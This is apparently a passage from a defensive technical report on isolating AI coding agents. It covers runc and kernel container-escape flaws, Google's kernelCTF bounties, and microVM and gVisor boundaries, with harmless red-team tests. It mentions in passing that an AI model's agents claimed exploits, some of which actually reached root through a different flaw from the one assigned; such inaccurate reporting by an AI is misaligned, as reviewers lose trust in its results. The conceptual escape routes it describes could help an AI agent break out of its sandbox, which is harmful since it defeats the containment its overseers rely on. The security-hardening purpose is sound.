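The table combines the maintainers' assessments of the defences against each flaw, from Sarai and OSV. "Not stated" means they did not assess that defence for that flaw, so it may or may not help. In rootless containers, runc runs as an ordinary user on the host, whereas with user namespaces alone it may still run as root.

| Defence | CVE-2025-31133 (hidden files) | CVE-2025-52565 (console) | CVE-2025-52881 (redirected writes) |
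|---|---|---|---|
| User namespaces that don't map the host's root user | Helps | Helps | Not stated |
| Non-root user in the container, with no way to become root | Helps | Helps | Not stated |
| AppArmor | The default Docker and Podman profile helps, but not in combination with CVE-2025-52881 | Most default profiles don't help; a custom one could, but might break ordinary containers and fails in combination with CVE-2025-52881 | Does not stop the full attack |
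| SELinux | Does not help | The default policy should help, but not in combination with CVE-2025-52881 | Does not stop the full attack; may limit the simpler one |
| Rootless containers | Not stated | Not stated | Helps |

Whether a mitigation works depends mostly on which process makes the harmful change. With the first two flaws, runc mistakenly exposes a file that a process in the container then has to write to, so limiting that process's rights helps. With the third flaw, runc does the writing, so the owner has to limit runc's rights. Rootless containers do this, and according to OSV they entirely prevent the privilege escalation.

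The same reasoning fills some of the gaps in the table, though less reliably than an assessment by the maintainers. CNCF lists a non-root user as a mitigation for all three flaws, but this probably overstates the protection against redirected writes, because the user inside the container doesn't affect what runc can write. Rootless containers normally run in a user namespace that doesn't map the host's root user, so they probably help against all three flaws. They are the best choice in the table for an agent that has to build images, if its tools work without root on the host.

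Switching to another runtime would not have been a reliable defence. Sarai reported that two alternatives, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. The maintainers of a third, LXC, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security bugs.

### Why the flaws are worse in combination

The default AppArmor profile blocks a container from writing to the /proc file that runc exposes through CVE-2025-31133. A team that tests this flaw alone on an unpatched practice machine will correctly record that AppArmor blocks the write, but the result holds only if the container has the profile. An attacker who also uses CVE-2025-52881 can stop runc from applying the profile, and then nothing blocks the write. SELinux's protection against the console flaw fails in the same way.

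AppArmor depends on runc to apply a profile to each container, so the two are not independent layers. A test of AppArmor alone can't reveal this dependency because the tester starts with the profile already applied. The team should therefore find out which program activates each defence. If that program is the one under attack, the defence provides much less protection than its own test suggests. Runc also sets up user namespaces, but the maintainers describe no way for these flaws to prevent that.

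A red team can safely look for such dependencies by removing one defence at a time on a practice machine. The team starts a container with its AppArmor profile switched off, which imitates the simpler effect of CVE-2025-52881, and checks what still limits the container. If root in the container is also root on the host, the sandbox was relying on the profile. The team then restores the profile and removes the next defence. This method needs no exploit and only one run per defence, whereas testing every combination soon becomes impractical. It doesn't cover the full version of CVE-2025-52881, in which runc makes the harmful change itself, so the team also has to check which user runc runs as.

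### Runtime flaws before and since

Runc had serious flaws before 2025. CVE-2019-5736 let a malicious container overwrite the runc program on the host. In "Leaky Vessels", the 2024 flaw described earlier, runc left a host directory open to the container. Both gave the container access to something on the host that runc should have kept out of its reach, whereas the 2025 flaws let the container misdirect runc's own actions. Marchand and colleagues built some of their benchmark tasks on older runc flaws.

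The 2025 patches didn't stop every attack that directs runc to the wrong path. In June 2026, Sarai disclosed in *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) that runc could follow a link in an image and delete a file with one particular name on the host, or create a few fixed links there. He scored it only 3.3 because the attacker can't choose the file's name or where the links point. Docker's users were safe because Docker puts a read-only layer over the affected directory, but Podman and containerd don't. The fixed versions are 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-47766* (2026) records that crun also followed a link in the same directory until version 1.28.

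More serious flaws appeared one level up, in containerd, which manages images and containers for Kubernetes and calls runc to create them. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) covers five flaws from June 2026. In one of them, CVE-2026-53488, containerd copied labels from an image to the container without checking them, and another program that acted on those labels could run a command on the host as a result. The flaw is fixed in containerd 2.3.2, 2.2.5, 2.1.9, 2.0.10 and 1.7.33, and owners who cannot yet update can allow only trusted images as a workaround. Docker's *CVE-2026-53488* credits three independent discoveries, including one by Anthropic's researchers working with Claude and one by a Google security team using Gemini. Repeated independent discovery makes it more likely that an attacker can find the same flaw, so owners may have little time between discovery and misuse.

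Containers that use a graphics processor (GPU) depend on additional privileged software, such as the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects them to the host's GPUs. The toolkit has had flaws similar to those in runc. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes one from 2024 in which a crafted image could gain access to the host's filesystem because an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. NVIDIA fixed another escape in July 2025. Dataconomy's *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (2025) reports that the company suggested disabling one of the toolkit's start-up steps on machines that could not be updated immediately. A 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-24260, also involves a gap between check and use. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, it affects versions up to 1.19.0, version 1.19.1 fixes it, and no workaround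 meets Red Hat's standards. A team that updates only runc on its GPU machines may therefore still be exposed.

Software written to sandbox agents can have such flaws as well. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed 18 vulnerabilities in its products OpenShell and NemoClaw. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that two flaws in OpenShell scored 9.9 out of 10. One allowed an escape from the sandbox, and the other was that the interface for creating sandboxes accepted settings it should have rejected. A third, less severe flaw let an attacker bypass OpenShell's network rules on Linux.

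### Patching as an exercise

A team can rehearse its response to a runtime flaw without using an exploit. The referee gives the team a real advisory and separately records how long it takes to find every affected machine, update them and prove that the updates worked, so a slow team can see which step delayed it.

The inventory has to include build machines, developers' laptops and the templates for new virtual machines, as well as the nodes where agents run. Some machines have more than one copy of runc, since Docker's packages include one, so the team needs to check the copy that the container software runs.

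Distributions often add fixes to older versions, so version numbers can mislead. For the containerd flaws of June 2026, Amazon Linux (2026) released corrected packages numbered 2.2.4, although the project's fix in that series is 2.2.5. A team that compares only the first part of the number would wrongly mark these machines as vulnerable. A machine with every available update can also remain vulnerable. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* lists the runc packages in two releases as vulnerable, even though the maintainers have published a fix. Many scanners can't identify these cases because they only read the version. Tenable's *Amazon Linux 2023 : containerd, containerd-stress (ALAS2023-2026-1897)* states that its scanner relies on the number the software reports and has not tested for the flaws. The team should therefore compare the complete package version with the distribution's advisory.

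Sometimes a vulnerability becomes public before a patch is available. CVE-2026-24260 was disclosed on 1 July 2026, and Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives 20 July as the date of the corrected package. The referee can include such a delay in the exercise by ruling that the patch won't arrive for two weeks. The team must then decide whether to stop building untrusted Dockerfiles, move those builds to disposable virtual machines, or accept the risk.

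After updating runc, the team should replace the running sandboxes. The new version protects containers started after the update, but it doesn't repair one that started earlier without its AppArmor profile or with an exposed file. If the team suspects an escape has already happened, it should also rebuild the host, since the update won't remove anything the attacker left there.

The team then confirms that the **mitigations are active** in a running container, and preferably checks from the host, because an attacker may control the tools inside. It looks up:

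- which host user the container's root user corresponds to;
- which user the agent's process really runs as;
- whether the process has its AppArmor profile or SELinux label, and whether the host enforces it or only logs violations;
- whether runc runs as root or as an ordinary user.

Reading the manifest is not enough for these checks, because containerd may fail to enforce the required settings. Cybersecurity Help's *Input validation error in containerd* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an image with an invalid user number run as root even though the owner had required a non-root user. Amazon Linux's *ALAS2023-2026-2131* (2026) describes another containerd flaw, which Amazon Linux fixed in September 2026. Restoring a container from a saved state bypassed the security settings of the place it was restored to. A platform that pauses and resumes its agents should therefore repeat these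 checks after a restore.

Finally, the team checks for **regressions**, meaning things that worked before the update and no longer do. Ubuntu released its fix, *USN-7851-1* (2025), on 4 November, then issued *USN-7851-2* (2025) on 24 November because the new version of runc had caused regressions in some of its packages. The runc maintainers had also found problems shortly before the disclosure. In one, a busy machine could fail to start a container and report a "possible attack detected" when there was no attack. Sarai estimated the worst-case failure rate at around 3%, and the public release included a fix.

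A quick test can easily miss a fault like this. If 3% of starts fail independently, there is about a 22% chance that 50 test starts would all succeed, and about a 5% chance that 100 would. The team should start at least 100 sandboxes under realistic load and run the agent's usual builds in them. It should also update a few machines first and the rest a day or so later. If something breaks, going back to the old runc would reopen all three flaws, so the team should decide beforehand which work it can suspend instead, starting with builds from repositories that nobody has reviewed.

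## Google's rewards for Linux kernel exploits

Even a fully updated runc doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel. Since 2020, Google has run an exercise that mostly tests the kernel. It hosts hardened Linux machines, invites anyone to attack them, and pays people who break out and retrieve a flag.

The original programme, kCTF, was a capture-the-flag contest on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a managed Kubernetes service. GKE and all its dependencies were in scope, according to Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations*, so participants didn't have to attack the kernel. LinuxSecurity's *google wants to make linux kernel flaws harder to exploit* reports that by 2022 participants had captured every flag by breaking out of a container through a kernel flaw. This is some evidence that the kernel was the easiest way out, although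 Google had also advertised its rewards largely for kernel exploits. In June 2023, Google moved kernel exploits into a separate programme, kernelCTF.

### How one kernel flaw can affect every container

Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) shows why a single kernel flaw matters so much. Kellermann recounts in *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* that he found it after a customer complained about log files that wouldn't decompress.

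Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in an in-memory page cache, and processes that open the same file normally share one cached copy. *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, by Arges, Zaman and Islam, points out that changing the cached copy of a program that runs with root privileges changes the program for every user until the kernel drops that copy from memory.

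A pipe passes data from one process to another. To avoid copying, the kernel can let a pipe refer directly to a page in the cache. From version 5.8, the kernel failed to reset a variable when it did this, and a leftover value could mark the page as memory the pipe could add data to. A process with read-only access to a file could therefore change the cached copy. LWN's *The "dirty pipe" vulnerability* notes that this worked even on read-only filesystems and on files marked as unchangeable.

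The container's other layers did little to prevent this. The process needed no special capability, and user namespaces made no difference, because the kernel had skipped the permission check. Namespaces limit which file paths are visible inside a container, but containers built from the same image often share the underlying files. Sharing a host directory read-only is normally a sound fix, but it failed too. Rapid7 notes that researchers have used public exploit code to escape containers in some cases.

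The fix is to update the kernel to 5.16.11, 5.15.25, 5.10.102 or later, or to a distribution's package that includes the patch. A team has to check which kernel version is running, since an installed update usually takes effect only after a reboot.

Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, two flaws disclosed in 2026, have different causes but the same effect on cached files. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Copy Fail and DirtyFrag*, Copy Fail changes a program in memory but not on disk. A reboot therefore removes the altered copy and some of the evidence, so a team that suspects an attack should save the machine's memory before rebooting.

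The Linux kernel has many flaws, but attackers reuse many of the same methods to exploit them. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 public kernel exploits since 2015 and identified 64 recurrent attack vectors. Google also pays people to attack its experimental defences, because a defence that breaks a common method can help against flaws nobody has found yet.

### Three targets

A version of the programme's rules that Google published around early 2024 describes three targets. Participants start without root privileges, and must gain them and escape their container to read the flag.

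| Target | Kernel | What Google wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| LTS | The latest long-term-support version, with io_uring disabled and, from version 6.6, nftables too | Whether a current kernel with less exposed code still has a way in |
| Mitigation | An older version with experimental defences, which Google updates rarely | Whether an exploit can clearly bypass those defences |
| COS | The configuration that GKE uses, with io_uring and nftables enabled | Whether the kernel under customers' containers has a way in |

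Google paid $21,337 for an LTS exploit. It added $10,000 if the exploit worked in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if the exploit did not need unprivileged user namespaces, and $20,000 if the flaw was previously unknown, for a maximum of $71,337. It paid $21,000 for a COS exploit, or half that if the exploit used user namespaces or io_uring.

Google treats user namespaces as a weakness because a process inside the container may be able to create new ones. The process is then root within its own namespace and can reach kernel code that normally only an administrator can use, such as the firewall code nftables. User namespaces can also limit the damage from an escape, and an owner can run the container in one while forbidding the agent from creating more.

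### From the flag to the payment

For a flaw that has no patch yet, the rules set out this order:

1. The researcher captures the flag and submits it with a hash of the exploit file. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the file's contents.
2. Within seven days, the researcher reports the flaw to the kernel's security team.
3. Once the patch is in the public source code, the researcher has seven days to add the details to the submission.
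4. After the flaw becomes public, the researcher waits a recommended 30 days and then publishes the exploit with a full explanation.
5. Google processes the submission and pays.

The hash proves that the researcher already had the exploit on the day of the claim, without telling Google anything about the unpatched flaw. Participants in the early contest worried that using an unknown flaw on a shared cluster would reveal it to rivals, so Google (2022) began accepting a hash first and asking for the flag only after the patch. KernelCTF later required both the hash and the flag at the start.

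A flag proves that someone crossed the boundary, but it doesn't show which flaw they used. OpenAI ran into this problem in autumn 2026, when an unreleased model searched the kernel for flaws and wrote exploits for them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the model's agents claimed 200 successful exploits in an early run, and that human reviewers found 20 had reached root through a different flaw from the one assigned. KernelCTF asks for the code changes that introduced and fixed the flaw, and an automated system runs the exploit repeatedly to measure its reliability. An in-house referee should also ask for an explanation of how each flag was captured, because the team may otherwise fix the wrong flaw.

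The 30-day wait gives owners time to update, but it can't keep a flaw secret. The fix for part of Dirty Frag entered the public source code on 5 May 2026. Another researcher, who didn't know the details were supposed to stay private, worked out an exploit from the fix and published it. This forced the finder to disclose everything on 7 May, according to Help Net Security's *Linux developers weigh emergency “killswitch” for vulnerable kernel functions* (2026). AI agents make this faster. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), they reproduced more than half of 100 kernelCTF vulnerabilities. Triggering a flaw is easier than building a full exploit, but an owner should probably count the days of exposure from the public fix, not the announcement.

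### Why Google also pays for known flaws

Google has paid more for unknown flaws from early on. In 2021, it offered $31,337 for exploiting a patched flaw and $50,337 for exploiting an unpatched one or using a new technique (Vela, *Trick & Treat!*, 2021). The higher reward makes sense because an unknown flaw is harder to find and reporting it leads to a fix for everyone who uses Linux.

Paying for a flaw that has already been fixed can still be worthwhile, because a fix in the public source code protects no machine until it is installed there. In *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0*, h0mbre describes finding a public patch for a flaw that still affected both Google's COS and LTS targets. Google then announced new versions of the targets, which also lacked the patch. A reward for known flaws therefore measures how far a deployed kernel lags behind public fixes. It also gives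 researchers more flaws with which to test the experimental defences.

An owner can measure this delay without any exploit, by recording when a fix became public and when each agent host restarted with it. For comparison, Cloudflare builds a new kernel about once a week and reboots its edge servers, which handle most customer traffic, every four weeks, according to Arges and colleagues. Many owners are slower. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* reports that several major long-term kernel series still lacked a fix from April when the flaw GhostLock became widely known in July 2026.

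### From exploit counts to a changed default

io_uring is a Linux interface for fast input and output. Instead of making a system call for each operation, a program puts its requests in a queue that it shares with the kernel. In its review of the programme, Google (2023) found that 60% of the submissions had exploited io_uring. The programme had paid $1.8 million since it began, about $1 million of it for io_uring. Every submission that bypassed Google's experimental defences had used it as well.

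The title of a mailing-list notice by a Google engineer, Koczka (2023), in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, gives both the number of exploits and the consequence. Google decided that only trusted components could safely use the interface. Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities* lists what changed:

- ChromeOS disabled io_uring until Google could find a way to sandbox it.
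- Android used a system-call filter to keep apps from using it, and planned SELinux rules that would restrict it to selected system processes.
- GKE Autopilot, the version of GKE in which Google manages the nodes, was to disable it by default.
- Google's own servers disabled it.

Google also changed the exercise in response to the results. It disabled io_uring on the LTS target, so researchers had to look for other weaknesses, and on the COS target it paid only half the reward for exploits that used io_uring. After in-house teams repair the most common weakness, they should likewise remove it from the next exercise, or at least give less credit for it. Otherwise, the attackers will keep using what they know.

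Once a few people had won money by exploiting io_uring, others had good reason to look for flaws there too, so the 60% doesn't prove that it was the worst-written part of the kernel. But Google had other reasons for its decision. The code was fairly new and still changing, its flaws gave attackers unusually powerful ways to manipulate the kernel, and most programs lose little when io_uring is disabled.

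A coding agent rarely needs io_uring. To disable it, the sandbox's filter has to block the call that sets up the queue, because the filter can't inspect the individual requests inside. The owner can test the block safely by running a small program that tries to create a queue and confirming that the call fails. The team should then run the agent's normal builds and tests, in case one of its tools depends on io_uring.

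### How far filtering helps

System-call filtering works against a kernel flaw when the flawed code can be reached only through calls the sandbox doesn't need. The table shows how much this varies among several flaws from 2025 and 2026. It combines details from Elastic Security Labs, ITPro, Calif's *A Race Within A Race* and Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* with the restriction that follows from each flaw's precondition. Fixing any of these flaws requires a kernel update.

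| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the owner can restrict before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Access to the kernel's encryption functions through a special type of socket | Refuse that type of socket, or disable the kernel module |
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500) | Permission to create user and network namespaces | Forbid the creation of new namespaces in the sandbox |
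| CVE-2025-38617, in network packet sockets | CAP_NET_RAW, which a process can get by creating a user namespace | Drop the capability and forbid new user namespaces |
| CVE-2026-72018, in SMC-D networking code | CAP_NET_ADMIN | Don't grant the capability |
| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | Ordinary calls for working with threads | Nothing practical |

A filter can block Copy Fail and still allow ordinary network connections, because the socket type is a plain number in the system call and the filter can refuse only the encryption type. But Elastic Security Labs warns that a machine with only this restriction may remain exposed to Dirty Frag, which doesn't need the same module. Allowing only the interfaces the agent needs is therefore better than blocking another one after each disclosure.

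This approach can't stop exploits of GhostLock, a flaw that had been in the kernel since 2011, because it would require forbidding threads, and no owner can do that in a sandbox where an agent compiles code. Its discoverers said their exploit worked 97% of the time and could escape containers. In May 2026, Linux developers were reviewing another stopgap, the "killswitch" in the title of the Help Net Security article. It would let an administrator disable a single kernel function until the next reboot, but would help only if the agent's programs can run without that function.

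Filtering still leaves a lot of kernel code within reach. In OpenAI's search, agents first picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users could reach, which came to about 7% of more than 40 million lines, or nearly three million. A container with a good filter exposes less than the desktop system OpenAI tested, but probably still far more than anyone can review by hand.

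### AI-assisted submissions

By 2026 researchers were using AI to win kernelCTF rewards. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes an automated system that, according to the company, had found more than 300 kernel bugs and contributed to several kernelCTF wins. The $10,500 in its headline, for one win in March, matches the 2024 rate for a COS exploit that uses user namespaces or io_uring, so Google had probably not changed the rate. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $17 million in rewards for 2025, but this covers all of its programmes and can't be compared with the $1.8 million for kernel exploits up to 2023.

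The amount of human help an AI needs depends on the model and the task. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an exploit that won a kernelCTF reward. It kept trying public techniques that didn't fit until an expert explained the kernel's memory layout. The paper concludes that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps.

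OpenAI's search in mid-October 2026 makes this conclusion look dated, at least for desktop systems. Its newer model produced working root exploits for 948 distinct flaws in the latest kernel, at an average cost of $1,279. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* compares that cost with contest prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit. The target was a stock desktop system with its standard protections, so the result doesn't show how many of the exploits would work from inside a restricted container, but even one in twenty would give an attacker about 47 ways to escape.

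The requirement to capture a flag also lets kernelCTF automatically reject invented flaws, since they can't produce one. Invalid reports have hurt other programmes. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its reward programme for open-source software until the end of the year. The company blamed automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Genuine flaws still add to kernel maintainers' work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500, and that one maintainer described his team as "completely overwhelmed".

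The published exploits are also used to test AI models. *ExploitGym* (2026) builds part of its benchmark from kernelCTF entries, which come with the exact kernel, its configuration and a working exploit. As with Kubernetes Goat, these exploits are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

### What silence about a component means

Paid researchers look for bugs where the rules reward finding them. InfoconDB's *Clash, Burn, and Exploit* describes how one team hurried to finish an nftables exploit just before Google removed nftables from the LTS target. A drop in nftables reports for that target after such a change would not be evidence that the nftables code had improved.

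Competition also hides flaws, because only the first submission for a flaw on each target earns a reward. u1f383 found two unknown flaws in the kernel's network scheduling code, but others exploited both first (*from zero to emo my journey of many failures in kernelCTF*, 2025). At a different contest, TyphoonPwn 2026, an intern had an exploit ready for another flaw in the same code but never demonstrated it, because the organizers closed the category after three winners. An AI system had reported that flaw two days before the contest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*. Other parts of the kernel may have gone unsearched while several people searched this code.

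SMC-D, networking code for IBM mainframes, was one such part. Ordinary machines couldn't run it, so few people had studied it. When developers reorganized the code, it became reachable on standard hardware, and an AI system from the security company XBOW found a way to gain root through it. Before that discovery, a count of past exploits would have made SMC-D look safer than io_uring. However many people take part in the programme, they have practically no chance of finding flaws in a component that none of them examines.

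Many reported exploits are therefore a good reason to disable an interface, but an owner shouldn't leave an interface the agent doesn't need enabled just because none have been reported. Systematic AI searches could make a lack of reports more informative, because they can cover unpopular code as thoroughly as popular code. If such a search covered a component and found nothing, that would be evidence that the component is secure, but only for that kernel version and against bugs that model could find.

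For now, searches are finding so many kernel flaws that a lack of reported exploits is not reassuring. Ten days after OpenAI's run began, maintainers had patched only 61 of the 948 flaws in the main kernel. An owner who isolates an untrusted agent with only a container should assume that a working kernel exploit exists, and keep anything the agent must not reach off that host. Virtual machines have flaws too. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports on one that gave a guest root access to its host. Google paid more than three times the 2024 maximum for an exploit on kernelCTF's LTS target, which suggests that it considers such escapes rarer or more damaging.

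## MicroVMs and user-space kernels: what a stronger boundary changes

When an agent runs in an ordinary container, every system call that the filter permits, such as one to read a file, goes straight to the host's kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 system calls to run without problems. An owner who assumes that someone has a working kernel exploit therefore needs other code between the agent and the host's kernel.

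MicroVMs and user-space kernels are two common ways to provide a stronger boundary. In a microVM, the virtual machine's own kernel handles the agent's system calls. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program on the host that handles them. With either one, the agent reaches the host's kernel only indirectly, through software that makes far fewer kinds of request. In the file-read traces below, the code that an attacker would have to defeat is in bold.

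### Firecracker

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, a host program that sets up a virtual machine and emulates its hardware. AWS built it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on shared machines, and has used it there since 2018. Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines using the processor's virtualization features. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process.

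Agache and colleagues kept Firecracker small to expose less code to attack. It had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, while QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, had more than 1.4 million lines. QEMU can emulate over 40 devices, including sound and video hardware, whereas Firecracker offered only disks, network cards, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller.

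A file read takes this path:

1. The agent's process requests the file from the **guest kernel**, the one inside the microVM.
2. If the contents aren't in the guest kernel's cache, it works out which disk blocks hold them and requests those blocks from the virtual disk.
3. **KVM** notifies the Firecracker process.
4. The **Firecracker process** finds the blocks in the storage behind the virtual disk, often just a large file on the host, and requests them from the host's kernel.
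5. The **host's kernel** reads the blocks from the physical disk.

The host handles only block numbers, so the names of the agent's files never leave the guest. AWS chose this design for security, because filesystem code is large and complex and the design keeps the host's filesystem code out of the guest's reach. For file reads, it also rules out redirected paths like those behind the runc flaws of November 2025. Because the guest has its own cache, a flaw like Dirty Pipe would alter a cached file only inside that microVM.

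An attacker usually has to control the guest kernel before they can send malformed requests to the virtual disk. A flaw in Firecracker's device code might then give them control of the Firecracker process, but a companion program called the jailer has already confined it. The jailer gives the process a nearly empty file tree and its own process and network namespaces, removes its privileges, and permits only 24 system calls. Ordinary containers use the same layers, but they work better here because Firecracker has one narrow job, so the system call filter can be strict.

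A flaw in KVM is more serious. KVM's roughly 120,000 lines run inside the host's kernel, where the jailer can't restrict them.

### Kata Containers

Kata Containers is an open-source container runtime that gives each Kubernetes pod its own virtual machine. The developers' slides from KVM Forum, a virtualization conference, list Firecracker, QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor as supported virtual machine monitors, so the code an attacker faces depends partly on which one the owner chooses. Containers in the same pod share a guest kernel, so a service that holds secrets shouldn't run in the agent's pod.

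The host sends commands to the guest through vsock, a direct channel that needs no network. A program in the guest called kata-agent, which has nothing to do with AI agents, receives them and manages the containers. According to the architecture document of Kata Containers, a container's files reach the guest as a virtual disk if the host's image storage is block-based. In all other cases the guest uses virtio-fs, a way of sharing a host folder with a virtual machine. With a shared folder, a read goes like this:

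1. The agent's process, in a container inside the virtual machine, requests the file from the **guest kernel**.
2. The guest kernel sends the host a request about a file in the shared folder.
3. **virtiofsd**, a helper process on the host, finds the file and requests its contents from the host's kernel.
4. The **host's kernel** looks the file up in its own filesystem and reads it from the disk.

KVM and the monitor's device code are also possible targets, although other components handle most of this read. The important difference from Firecracker's virtual disk is that operations on files and names cross the boundary. Virtiofsd has to confine each operation to the shared folder, and if it fails to, the damage depends on its permissions on the host.

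### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, doesn't need a guest kernel or virtual devices. Its main program, the Sentry, implements Linux's system calls in Go, another language that prevents many memory errors. gVisor's *Security Model* states that no call passes directly through to the host. Each has an independent implementation, which is unlikely to have the same bugs as Linux.

1. The agent's process makes a system call, and gVisor redirects it to the **Sentry**.
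2. If the file isn't open yet, the Sentry requests it from the **Gofer**, a separate host process that manages the container's files. The Gofer opens the file and returns an open reference to it.
3. The Sentry uses this reference to request the contents from the **host's kernel**, which reads them from the disk.

If directfs and host networking are off, an attacker who takes over the Sentry can't open host files or create network sockets on the host without a further flaw, either in the Gofer or in the few host calls that the Sentry can make. Directfs lets the Sentry open files itself, and host networking lets it create sockets. An owner can instead have the Gofer perform every file operation. A team should record which options were on, because gVisor's boundary can differ considerably between configurations.

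gVisor is not obviously weaker than a virtual machine. gVisor's developers argue that a virtual machine is only as secure as the host code it exposes, and that code emulating a device can be more complex than a simple system call. They have an interest in defending their design, but AWS removed most devices from Firecracker for much the same reason.

Neither approach does much about leaks through shared hardware, such as a processor cache that two workloads use. gVisor relies on the host to prevent them. Agache and colleagues recommend precautions including turning off hyperthreading, which runs two workloads on one processor core, and not sharing files between microVMs. These leaks matter mainly to owners who run agents for different customers on one machine.

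### Flaws in the boundary itself

*CVE-2026-47243* (Bombo, 2026) describes a serious flaw in one configuration of Kata 3.30, which ran the virtiofsd helper as root with its sandbox and system-call filter both switched off. An attacker with root in the guest could make the helper create links outside the shared folder, in sensitive places on the host. Version 3.31.0 fixes the flaw. For owners who can't update yet, SentinelOne suggests switching on the helper's sandbox and filter. The attacker didn't need a flaw in KVM, and if something like the jailer had confined virtiofsd, the same mistake would have put much less of the host at risk.

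The precondition, root in the guest, was less of an obstacle than it sounds, because another Kata flaw let an attacker gain it from a container. *CVE-2026-24834*, published by Edera, which sells a competing product, stresses that the hypervisor still kept the attacker from reaching the host or other virtual machines. A team could reasonably record that result as "contained". But on a machine that also had CVE-2026-47243, the attacker would have had everything needed to continue to the host, so each layer needs its own score.

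Firecracker's device code has also had a flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes how an attacker with root in the guest could change a virtual device's settings after the device was active, which made Firecracker write outside the intended memory. The attacker could crash the Firecracker process, and might have been able to run code on the host under further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. The flaw affected only users who had enabled PCI, an optional way of connecting virtual devices. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it, and disabling PCI is a workaround. Firecracker is written in Rust, which makes such memory errors rarer but doesn't prevent all of them. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting the flaw.

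Some flaws are in the programs that set up the boundary. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) concerns the jailer, which could overwrite files on the host by following a link. An attacker needed access to the jailer's folder on the host, which an agent in the guest normally lacks. AWS fixed the flaw in versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1, and owners who haven't upgraded can restrict the folder to trusted users. In 2025, gVisor's runtime, runsc, also had a flaw, which Mondoo attributes to a process that started with root-like permissions and let ordinary users read restricted files.

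Of these five flaws, only CVE-2026-5747 was in code that imitates hardware. The sample is tiny, but it suggests a team shouldn't spend all its time attacking virtual devices.

### What an exercise has to add

The team should first check that the stronger boundary is in use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk, which offers gVisor, Kata and virtual machines based on Amazon's Nitro. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that at Hawk's standard level, a service whose author didn't name a runtime normally runs under runc, with no kernel boundary. This happens because Kubernetes has no default for this setting, so every pod has to name its runtime. A quick test is to compare the kernel version inside the sandbox with the node's. If they match, the pod may be an ordinary container, and the node's records will show whether it is.

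The checks from a container exercise still apply to the pod's settings. The Cyber Scheme's *Virtualisation and Containerisation*, part of a British syllabus for security testers, adds shared folders, communication with virtual devices and snapshot handling. The table covers these and the other parts that a container exercise tends to leave out.

| Part | How it can fail | Harmless test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
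| Device emulation | A malformed request from the guest triggers a bug in the monitor | Compare the monitor's version with advisories, and the guest's devices with an approved list | Update; remove devices the agent doesn't need |
| Shared folders | The helper accepts a path outside the folder, or the owner shares too much | Put a marker file beside the shared folder and check that root in the guest can't see it | Share less, share read-only, or use a virtual disk |
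| Guest-to-host channel | A host program trusts what the guest sends | On a spare machine, send malformed messages to a copy of the program and check that it rejects them | Validate every message; accept only the commands needed |
| Helper processes on the host | A helper has more rights than its job requires | On the host, look up its user, namespaces and system-call filter | Run it without root and confine it |
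| Metadata service | The guest can get the machine's cloud credentials | Try to connect from the guest, and disconnect without requesting anything | Block the address from outside the guest |
| Snapshots | Saved memory contains secrets, or a restore brings back old software | Put a dummy secret in memory, take a snapshot, and check who can read it | Restrict access; take snapshots before secrets arrive; update after a restore |

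The metadata service is a network address where a cloud machine can look up its own configuration, often including temporary credentials. Both containers and virtual machines can reach it, though an owner might wrongly expect a virtual machine to block access. METR blocks it for every sandbox on Hawk's Kubernetes clusters, whatever network access a task requests. Firecracker also has a metadata service that the owner can configure for the guest, and a team should check what it contains.

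A red team should still test the network when the guest has no network card. In the most restrictive Kata set-up that METR describes, the guest has no card, and a relay carries each connection to a proxy on the node. Code inside the guest can't loosen the proxy's rules, but the proxy has to handle whatever the guest sends, so the team should test it like any other host-side program. METR also notes that none of its network settings stop an agent from sending data to a permitted host, with a partial exception for GitHub.

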